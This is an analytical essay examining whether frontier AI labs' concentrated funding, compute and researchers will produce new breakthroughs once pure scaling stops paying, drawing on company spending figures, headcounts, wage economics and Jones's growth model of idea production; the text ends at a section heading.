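# Will the money and researchers gathered at a few AI labs produce the next breakthroughs?

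## The claim and the terms it uses

Most work at the leading edge of artificial intelligence (AI) now happens inside a few frontier labs, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Industry made over 90 per cent of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to the Stanford figures in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. OpenAI and Anthropic are together expected to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres, chips and computing power through the end of 2030, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud*.

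Since about 2020, these labs have improved their models largely by scaling up methods they already had. Many people expect scaling to stop producing worthwhile gains at some point. Some of them infer that the labs will then find new methods, since they have the money and researchers to look for them. Others doubt that more money and researchers lead to new ideas. The end of scaling might delay progress by a few months if the first group is right, or by many years if the second is.

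### Compute, scaling and efficiency

Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or in chips multiplied by time, so 1,000 chips running for thirty days supply as much as 2,000 of the same chips running for fifteen. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use compute in two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Labs also need compute to serve their users, and they set some aside, called experimental compute, for trial runs and for trying out ideas.

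Pure scaling means improving a model with more compute and data while the method stays essentially the same. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an older example in which increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to about 75 per cent.

The other way to improve is to get more out of each chip. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, *A*, as 1/*C*, where *C* is the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Growth in *A* is algorithmic progress. *C* halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to a 2024 estimate quoted in *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At that pace, a result that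 took 1,000 chips for a month would take 125 of the same chips for a month two years later, an eightfold rise in *A*. Under pure scaling, the lab buys more chips and *A* stays the same.

Much algorithmic progress consists of routine efficiency gains, which achieve the same results with fewer resources. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, described one such gain, the value function, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form grades a model only once it has finished, perhaps after thousands of steps. A value function estimates along the way whether the attempt is going well, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks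 labs could do all the same things without them, "just more slowly".

A breakthrough is a new method that opens capabilities the old method would not have reached at any affordable scale. The most likely recent example is the reasoning model of 2024, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, points out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically improves what a model can do without changing how well it predicts text. Nobody has trained a vastly larger model without such reasoning to see whether size alone would have produced the same capabilities, so calling it a breakthrough involves some judgement. An average such as the eight-month halving time mixes breakthroughs with routine gains, so a steady average doesn't prove that breakthroughs arrive steadily.

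### The inference step by step

With these terms the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pure scaling will stop paying. The evidence is the performance of recent models, together with the supply of data and chips.
2. Further progress then needs new ideas. This depends on how far AI can improve, and by what means, once compute grows slowly.
3. Ideas come from research effort, which combines researchers, experimental compute and AI systems that do research. Growth theory, time series of algorithmic efficiency, the histories of past breakthroughs and experiments with AI researchers bear on how much an extra unit of effort yields.
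4. Money and researchers are at record levels in a few labs. Company accounts and employment figures can settle most of this.
5. So those labs will probably find the ideas. Studies of concentrated funding in other sciences bear on the conclusion, as do the recent hiring drives, the new research companies and the forecasts of experts.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends a bold version of the claim in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the labs try proposals they already have, after which scaling resumes. In this version, the ideas already exist, and the labs only need to pick the right one and supply the chips. But Alexander also thinks that labs will not risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling the current one still produces results. If so, much of the labs' record research effort is not going into breakthroughs,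 and premise 4 supports the conclusion less than the totals suggest.

Alexander has a second argument, for readers who think a new paradigm must still be invented. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its usual form, the chance of lasting at least another *x* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*), so there is a 50 per cent chance of ending within *t* years and a 25 per cent chance of ending within *t*/3. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the corresponding periods are sixteen years and about five. He gives only the results, but this formula reproduces them.

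The formula contains no term for money or researchers, so Alexander accounts for them separately. He argues that as a field matures, its discoveries get harder and more people join, and that these two effects roughly cancel, which keeps the interval between advances about constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown at what he calls an unprecedented pace for a science, he expects the next advance sooner than the rule implies. This step restates premise 3 with an added quantitative claim, that the two effects roughly cancel, and it needs its own evidence.

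*If Anyone Builds It* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Humans learn from far less data than AI models and run on about 100 watts, so much more efficient learning is possible in principle. Top researchers now earn seven-figure salaries, annual private investment runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, and humanity has a good record when its best minds work on something they know is possible. The comparison with humans is a sound reply to anyone who thinks the obstacles are permanent, but it doesn't show when they will be overcome. The sun shows that fusion power is possible, and physicists have worked on fusion power stations for some seventy years without building a commercial one.

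Both versions leave a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. Few would dispute that research effort produces ideas, but the conclusion follows only if it produces enough of them, soon enough, and in these labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recounts that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. A record level of effort may therefore produce no more than the usual rate of progress.

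### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Sutskever largely accepts the first two premises but has doubts about what the money buys. In the interview with Patel, he divided the recent history of AI into two periods. Roughly from 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tinkered and looked for interesting results. Roughly from 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling. Researchers had found that training a neural network of a certain size with enough compute and data would give results, and that increasing all three would give better ones. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. Funding research is riskier because a company pays people to look for new ideas and may get nothing back.

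He gave two reasons why this period was ending. Data for pretraining is finite, and the scale is already so large that he did not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything, although he thought it would certainly make a difference. He concluded that it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

He said scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone began to do the same thing and the world ended up with more companies than ideas. He thinks research has at least two bottlenecks: ideas, and the compute and engineering needed to realize them. In the 1990s, he says, people had quite good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. Now there is enough compute that, in his view, proving an idea does not obviously take much more. If he is right, the resource the frontier labs have most of is no longer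 scarce. He has an interest in this view, since his own company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting that good ideas can beat larger budgets.

Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever wrote on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). He was correcting the many readers who had taken the interview as an announcement that scaling was over. His periods are also less distinct than they sound. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmark discoveries includes two from the middle of the age of scaling: training on human feedback in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

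### Whether scaling has stopped by late 2026

Scaling has not reached its limits, although informed people still disagree about how close they are. In November 2026 a panel of twelve experts published Stanford's third five-yearly report on the state of AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel found that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that compute for frontier models cost too much. It expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

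Later that month Pachocki published figures that labs normally keep to themselves, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in material held back from its training. On a dataset from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) took the figures as support from inside a closed lab for his view that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, then released Anthropic's curve, which is also falling.

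This is good evidence against a plateau in pretraining, but weaker evidence for pure scaling, because a plot of loss against calendar time cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. The commenter treats this as the default hypothesis, without claiming to know that it is true. If it is, the slope is steep because OpenAI is catching up, and it will not stay that steep.

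GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, nearly as much as the fitted line gives for the four years to early 2026, so OpenAI's base models seem to have improved little between GPT-4 and the recent jump. The models' abilities still grew a great deal in those years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and post-training. So when one kind of scaling slowed, another method was already available. This is some of the better recent evidence for the inference, though it is a single case.

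That method also becomes expensive to scale. When reinforcement learning used, say, one hundredth as much compute as pretraining, a lab could increase it tenfold and add only about 9 per cent to total training compute. Once the two use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) makes the general point and infers that further large increases are becoming prohibitively expensive. The premise that the two now use about equal amounts is shaky, because Sutskever got it from posts on Twitter.

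Broader measures of capability show no stall either. METR's capability index for Anthropic's models has trended upward by about 29 points a year, and a reader's refit in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the slope may have steepened with Anthropic's Mythos model. Such indices rely on tasks that a computer can mark, and everyday work is messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the length of task OpenAI's systems could handle in the company's internal work still grew from June to October, but much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks implied.

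Premise 1 is therefore a prediction, and the question is whether the labs will make the next breakthroughs if pure scaling stops producing worthwhile gains.

### What it would mean for scaling to stop

People use the phrase for at least three different events, and each would call for a different kind of idea.

One is lower returns, where each increase in compute improves models less than the one before. In a sense this has always been so. In CSET's example, spending ten times as much cut failures from 35 to 25 in every hundred programs, which is a respectable gain for $100 million but a doubtful one if the next step costs $1 billion. Whether returns are falling also depends on the measure. OpenAI expects improvements in loss to shrink as models approach the unknown floor set by the randomness of text, but expects each small improvement to bring a larger leap in intelligence. If returns do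 fall on the measures that customers pay for, the remedy is a method that turns compute into capability more efficiently.

Even with all the chips it wanted, a lab could run out of good new text to train on. More chips would then help only if the lab could use them to generate useful training material, as in reinforcement learning, where a model works through problems with checkable answers. Otherwise the lab would need a model that learns more from each example. Sutskever sees current models' need for so many examples as part of their most basic shortcoming, which is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

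Growth in compute may also slow because money, electricity or chips run short, even if there is still enough data and returns have not fallen. Routine efficiency gains would then be very valuable, since doubling *A* does as much for a training run as doubling the number of chips. But experiments draw on the same supply of compute, so the labs would need ideas more while finding it harder to expand the compute used to test them.

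## What the labs spend and whom they employ

The total money and number of researchers at a few labs are at record levels. But most of the money in the largest totals goes to things other than research, and research budgets cover much besides new ideas. Outsiders can use company records to estimate how much of the money goes to research compute and, less precisely, to experimental compute, but they don't know how much goes to untried methods.

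### From data centres to research compute

The largest sums go to construction. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Over the first nine months of the year, their investment equalled 2.3 per cent of US gross domestic product. The largest data-centre companies will invest more than $1 trillion in 2027 if they follow the trend in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry.

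Much of this capacity has little to do with frontier research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates for mid-2025 assigned about half of Meta's machine-learning compute to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

Anthropic filed the preliminary prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026. The company had long-term commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing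 shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The analyst Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. This spending is small next to the commitments, and the money Anthropic has yet to spend has not paid for any research so far.

Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of the first-half bill, or 27 per cent. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users took at most another $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, relaying the Financial Times, assigned everything except the paying customers' share to research and training. That overstates research and training, because the remainder also covers free users and employees who use Claude, Anthropic's model, for other work.

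OpenAI's figures are older and less reliable. They come from press reports on documents the company gave investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI took $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users and $1 billion for research compute from those reports. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, which puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at about $2 billion. On that assumption, OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute that year, of which $5 billion, almost three quarters, went to research and development (R&D).

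Epoch AI reports a projected R&D compute bill of about $9 billion for OpenAI in 2025. The bill nearly doubled that year even though R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell to roughly half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also cites press reports that put Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving users, which makes R&D about 60 per cent of the total. Both companies have devoted at least half of their compute to R&D in every year for which estimates exist, but their shares have not followed a common trend.

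In 2024 the five big technology companies invested slightly more than $230 billion, and OpenAI spent about 2 per cent as much on R&D compute. The comparison is loose, because data centres last for years and OpenAI rented its chips, but it shows that construction spending is a poor guide to how much any one lab spends on research.

### What research compute pays for

The best-known expense within R&D is the final training run, which produces the version of a model that the lab releases. Epoch AI estimated that these runs cost OpenAI about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the $5 billion it spent on R&D compute. The other 90 per cent went to experiments and other work. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch AI estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the lowest values gives $130 million, and multiplying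 the highest gives $1.2 billion. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations in training and converted that to dollars.

The exact figure is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that final training runs take a small part of R&D compute spending. Even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would account for less than a quarter of it. Changing the accounting assumption makes little difference. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years instead of two, R&D compute spending would have been $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8 per cent.

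One company in one year could still be an exception. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared a year of spending with the models each company released in the year that began one quarter later, since a lab pays for a model's development before its release. They then converted the operations in each final run into dollars:

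cost = operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Neither utilisation nor price is public, so Denain and Wu drew values at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times and examined the spread of results. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI.

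MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The middle estimate makes up about 40 per cent of the company's training compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share of final runs falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5. That is a lower bound, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed total covers only compute from outside suppliers and leaves out research on its own machines. Denain and Wu also give inconsistent ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. Halving utilisation doubles the estimated cost of a run.

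All these figures measure spending in dollars. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait between runs or fix failed ones, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. But none of these problems is large enough to make final training runs the main use of R&D compute at any of the three companies.

The 90 per cent includes routine work as well as exploration. It covers small-scale trial runs before a large one, the generation of artificial training data, models the lab never releases, and basic research. Training fifty small models to find the best settings for a design the lab has already chosen counts as experimental compute, just as testing a replacement for the transformer does. OpenAI's own labels suggest that much of the work was of the more routine kind. The company classed $3 billion of its 2024 compute as training,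 but final runs took only about $500 million, so around $2.5 billion of "training" went on something else. This inference is tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research.

Public data don't show how labs divide their R&D budgets between people, data, experimental compute and running models for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists this division among the biggest unknowns in the field. Separating spending on tuning from spending on untried methods would require still more detail. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic removed the details of what drove the speedup from the published report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*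 (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons will still apply next year, so this gap in the evidence may last.

If OpenAI spent a tenth of its other R&D compute budget on untried methods in 2024, that was about $450 million. If it spent half, that was $2.25 billion. Without the actual share, the estimate has a fivefold range, much wider than the uncertainty about final training runs. Sutskever's complaint that everyone in the industry began to do the same thing suggests a figure near the low end, but he wasn't reporting a measurement. Even $450 million is twice what Z.ai spent in a year on all its R&D compute, so a frontier lab can devote a small part of its budget to exploration and still explore on a larger scale than a smaller company could.

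### Employees and researchers

Epoch AI tracks staff numbers at the leading AI companies along with their revenue and compute. Its data to 2025 imply that OpenAI's workforce grew about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold. The headcounts are uncertain, because market-research firms have estimated OpenAI's workforce since 2023 at about twice the number in media reports.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a firmer count. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is 5.6-fold growth in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI filed its listing documents confidentially, so it has published no equivalent count.

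These counts include employees who do no research, and a company with customers needs many of them. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, and growth on that scale takes salespeople, lawyers, accountants and support staff. Total headcount can therefore grow much faster than research staff. A lab that grew from 500 researchers among 1,000 employees to 1,000 researchers among 4,000 would quadruple its headcount but only double its research staff.

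The line between researchers and other staff is also hard to draw. An engineer who keeps 50,000 chips running together may contribute more to an experiment than the person who proposed it. Headcount also leaves out AI systems that do research work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. Headcount therefore overstates the number of human researchers, but total research effort may be growing faster than that number.

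### How concentrated the resources are

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute five leading labs used in December 2025 for research, training and serving users combined. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

| Lab | Middle estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
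| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The middle estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running at that point and the five labs used 38 per cent of them; if it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the labs used 51 per cent. Epoch AI, working from earlier and more tentative estimates, judged that the five probably used less than half.

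OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had about 18 per cent of the world's computing power on the shorter delay, were growing faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world total tripled. If the two labs kept growing a third faster than the total, they would double their share in about two and a half years. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, and it may well fail because the chip industry might not be able to supply enough chips for that growth.

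Nobody has measured the labs' share of experimental compute, which is the share that matters for breakthroughs. Experimental compute is probably more concentrated than compute as a whole, because much of the AI capacity outside the labs is used to recommend videos, place advertisements or run finished models. The few available comparisons fit this. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's over a later twelve-month period, and 23 times as much as Z.ai's. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two Chinese companies combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

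There seems to be no comparable estimate of the labs' share of AI researchers. Making one would require a count of research staff at each lab and an agreed definition of who else in the world counts as an AI researcher, and the public figures include neither. Industry's share of notable frontier models, over 90 per cent in 2025, is a poor substitute because it measures where people build the largest models, and the ideas in those models may have come from elsewhere. A few labs plausibly employ a large part of the field's talent, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about compute.

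### When money raises pay

Labs can also spend more on research without getting much more of it. Few people have the skills to do frontier AI research, and training more takes years. When every lab tries to hire them at once, much of the extra money may go into paying the same people more.

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), University of Chicago economist Austan Goolsbee used survey data on pay to show that US federal research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, above all in fields tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most R&D spending at the time went on salaries, and higher wages increased the number of scientists only slightly. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such funding achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they counted higher wages as more research.

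When pay rises, the number of researchers a lab employs grows more slowly than its spending on them. If a lab doubles that spending while pay per researcher rises by 60 per cent, it employs 25 per cent more researchers (2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25).

In general, the effect of spending on the number of researchers depends on the elasticity of supply, *e*, which is the percentage increase in the number of researchers for each one per cent increase in pay. If *e* is constant, the number of researchers grows in proportion to spending raised to the power *e*/(1 + *e*). In the example, *e* is about 0.47 and the power is about 0.32, so ten times the spending would only about double the number of researchers. If *e* were 4, the power would be 0.8 and the number would increase more than sixfold.

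Pay at the frontier labs is high. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Anthropic's personnel costs were $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. If its workforce grew at the average rate of 2.7-fold over that year, the cost per employee rose by about 30 per cent. But nearly two thirds of the latest total was stock, whose accounting cost depends on the company's valuation, so the cost per employee is not a clean measure of what it took to hire people.

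Even at face value, these numbers suggest that Anthropic added staff much more easily than the lab in the example. A single lab can do this by hiring people away from other labs, universities and technology companies, but the field as a whole cannot grow that way. When a researcher moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, Anthropic's research effort goes up, but the world's may not change. Meta's very large pay offers and investors' funding of neolabs have increased competition for the same people. Over the years, the supply of researchers should become more responsive to pay, as high salaries draw students and scientists from other fields into AI. In the meantime, pay data from one company will make the field's research effort look easier to expand than it is.

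Goolsbee's result applies less directly to AI labs than to the research he studied, because salaries are a smaller part of the labs' costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on compute as on all its personnel. But chips can also become scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. After such a rise, a lab that doubles its spending gets only 54 per cent more hours on the same chips. Newer chips have historically provided about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, which offsets much of such a rise, while researchers don't become cheaper through any comparable annual improvement.

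## Theory: how research effort turns into ideas

Even if a lab turns its money into more researchers and experiments, the number of ideas it gets depends on how often its people duplicate work and how quickly the easy discoveries run out. Economists' standard model of these two effects suits the steady improvements that make up most algorithmic progress better than it suits breakthroughs. A breakthrough is a single event, and nobody knows whether the next one will take twice the effort spent so far or a million times as much, so a model of it has to start from probabilities.

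### The growth model

The standard model comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth theories of the time implied that an economy would grow faster if it put more resources into research. The record of the industrial countries did not bear this out, so Jones changed the equation for new ideas to fit it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies his equation to AI. With *R* for research effort and *A* for algorithmic efficiency, it reads:

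dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and θ (theta) is a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises the rate only 1.41 times, because some of the extra researchers repeat what others are doing at the same time. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pools the results of many earlier studies to estimate the size of the effect. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to fit such equations to data, describes the pooled result as fairly strong diminishing returns, which implies a λ below 1.

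The exponent β (beta) represents how much harder ideas become to find as *A* rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β). If β is positive, the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain when *A* is higher. With β = 1, for example, doubling *A* halves the growth rate that a fixed effort produces. If β is zero, a fixed effort sustains constant growth, and if β is negative, growth speeds up without any extra effort.

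Studies of other industries usually find a positive β. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Keeping this up took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2020 as in the early 1970s, according to *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*.

When efficiency grows at a constant rate, *R*^λ must grow exactly as fast as *A*^β. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power, so λ · g_R = β · g_A, or:

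g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

When effort grows steadily and β is positive, the growth rate of efficiency moves towards this rate. If *A* grows faster than this, *A*^β grows faster than *R*^λ and growth in *A* slows, while if *A* grows more slowly, its growth speeds up. The ratio λ/β is the return to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates it at about 1 for AI, based on rough evidence that effort and efficiency have both tripled each year.

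The formula includes the growth rate of effort but not its level. In the long run, a field with ten times the effort reaches a higher level of efficiency, but its efficiency grows no faster unless its effort also grows faster. This weakens the inference about the frontier labs, which starts from how much money and how many researchers they have. If Jones's model is right, even a record level of effort cannot keep progress at its present pace unless effort keeps growing.

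### If effort stops growing

The simplest case is λ = β = 1, where there is no duplication and the return to research is 1. The term in *A* then drops out of the equation, leaving dA/dt = θ · R, so each unit of effort adds the same absolute amount to efficiency.

Suppose effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, and set today's efficiency at 1. If effort keeps tripling, so does efficiency, which reaches 3^5, or 243, after five years. If effort instead stays at today's level, efficiency rises by the same amount each year. That amount is ln 3, or about 1.10, because a quantity that triples every year is rising at any moment by ln 3 times its own size per year, and today's size is 1. After five years, efficiency is 1 + 5 × 1.10, or about 6.5. It more than doubles in the first year but grows only about 20 per cent in the fifth, and it would take 220 years to reach 243.

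In the second case, the labs keep every researcher and every chip, and their yearly effort stays at the highest level in the field's history. Modest growth wouldn't change the result much. World research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If growth in AI research effort slowed to 5 per cent a year rather than stopping, efficiency would rise 7.2-fold in five years instead of 6.5-fold. Jones makes a similar point about the US economy, which has grown faster than its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because a rising share of the world's people do research. He warns that growth could slow markedly when such one-off gains end.

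If research effort tripled every year for five more years, it would reach 243 times today's level. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, and if its staff grew at that rate, it would have about 1.3 million in 2031. Most of the growth in effort would therefore have to come from chips and from AI systems that do research.

Better algorithms also make AI systems better researchers, which changes the calculation. Suppose the number of people and chips stays fixed while research effort rises in proportion to *A*^φ (phi). If φ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency doubles research effort, and with λ = β = 1 efficiency grows 14-fold in five years instead of 6.5-fold. If φ is 1, efficiency keeps tripling with no new people or chips. Growth accelerates by itself when (λ/β) · φ exceeds 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a similar condition, but splits φ into the effect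 of efficiency on AI capabilities and the effect of capabilities on research effort. Its tentative calculation puts AI below the threshold, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

### What a burst of hiring adds

If the labs doubled their research effort, growth in efficiency would immediately rise by a factor of 2^λ. With λ = 1 it would double, and with λ = 0.25 it would rise by only 19 per cent. The return to research, λ/β, doesn't determine the size of this jump, because it is 1 whether both exponents are 1 or both are 0.25.

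The table compares three such pairs. In each, effort and efficiency have been tripling yearly. Effort then doubles at once and keeps tripling yearly from the higher level. After *t* years, efficiency is (2^λ − (2^λ − 1) · 3^(−βt))^(1/β) times what it would have been without the doubling. The last column shows how much efficiency grows if effort levels off instead, calculated as (1 + 5β · ln 3)^(1/β).

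| λ and β | Growth rate just after effort doubles, relative to before | Efficiency after one year, relative to the old path | Efficiency after five years, relative to the old path | Five-year growth in efficiency if effort levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 6.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.93 | 14-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 32-fold |

In all three cases, efficiency ends up at twice its old path, since the long-run gain is 2^(λ/β). When efficiency triples each year, it doubles in about seven and a half months. Doubling effort would therefore bring later results forward by at most that much, and with heavy duplication the labs would wait years for most of the gain.

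But with low exponents, a freeze also slows progress less. With λ and β at 0.25, efficiency still grows 32-fold in five years of level effort. So if the return is 1, someone who thinks extra researchers mostly repeat each other's work should expect less from a hiring drive and worry less about its end.

Past data are a poor guide to which row is right. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data show only the ratio of the two rates. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much this limits the evidence. If the two series have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for estimating λ and β separately is only 1 − ρ² times the actual number. In a well-known dataset on US productivity and research from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 annual observations count as about three. Their best estimate of λ from these data was 1.33, with a standard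 error of about 0.8, and they could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research had no effect. They conclude that anyone who believes the growth in researchers drove US productivity must have other reasons for believing it.

AI has a much shorter history, and its progress has been just as steady, which helps in measuring the return but not λ. λ would be easier to estimate from a sudden jump or stall in one lab's effort, or from a survey that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes. The survey would ask managers how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they answered that doubling both would make them 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.58.

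A burst of hiring may also raise *R* by a smaller percentage than it raises headcount because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, an extra researcher may be less productive than the average one. A lab that has already hired the people it most wanted would then have to more than double its staff to double its effort.

### A single discovery of unknown difficulty

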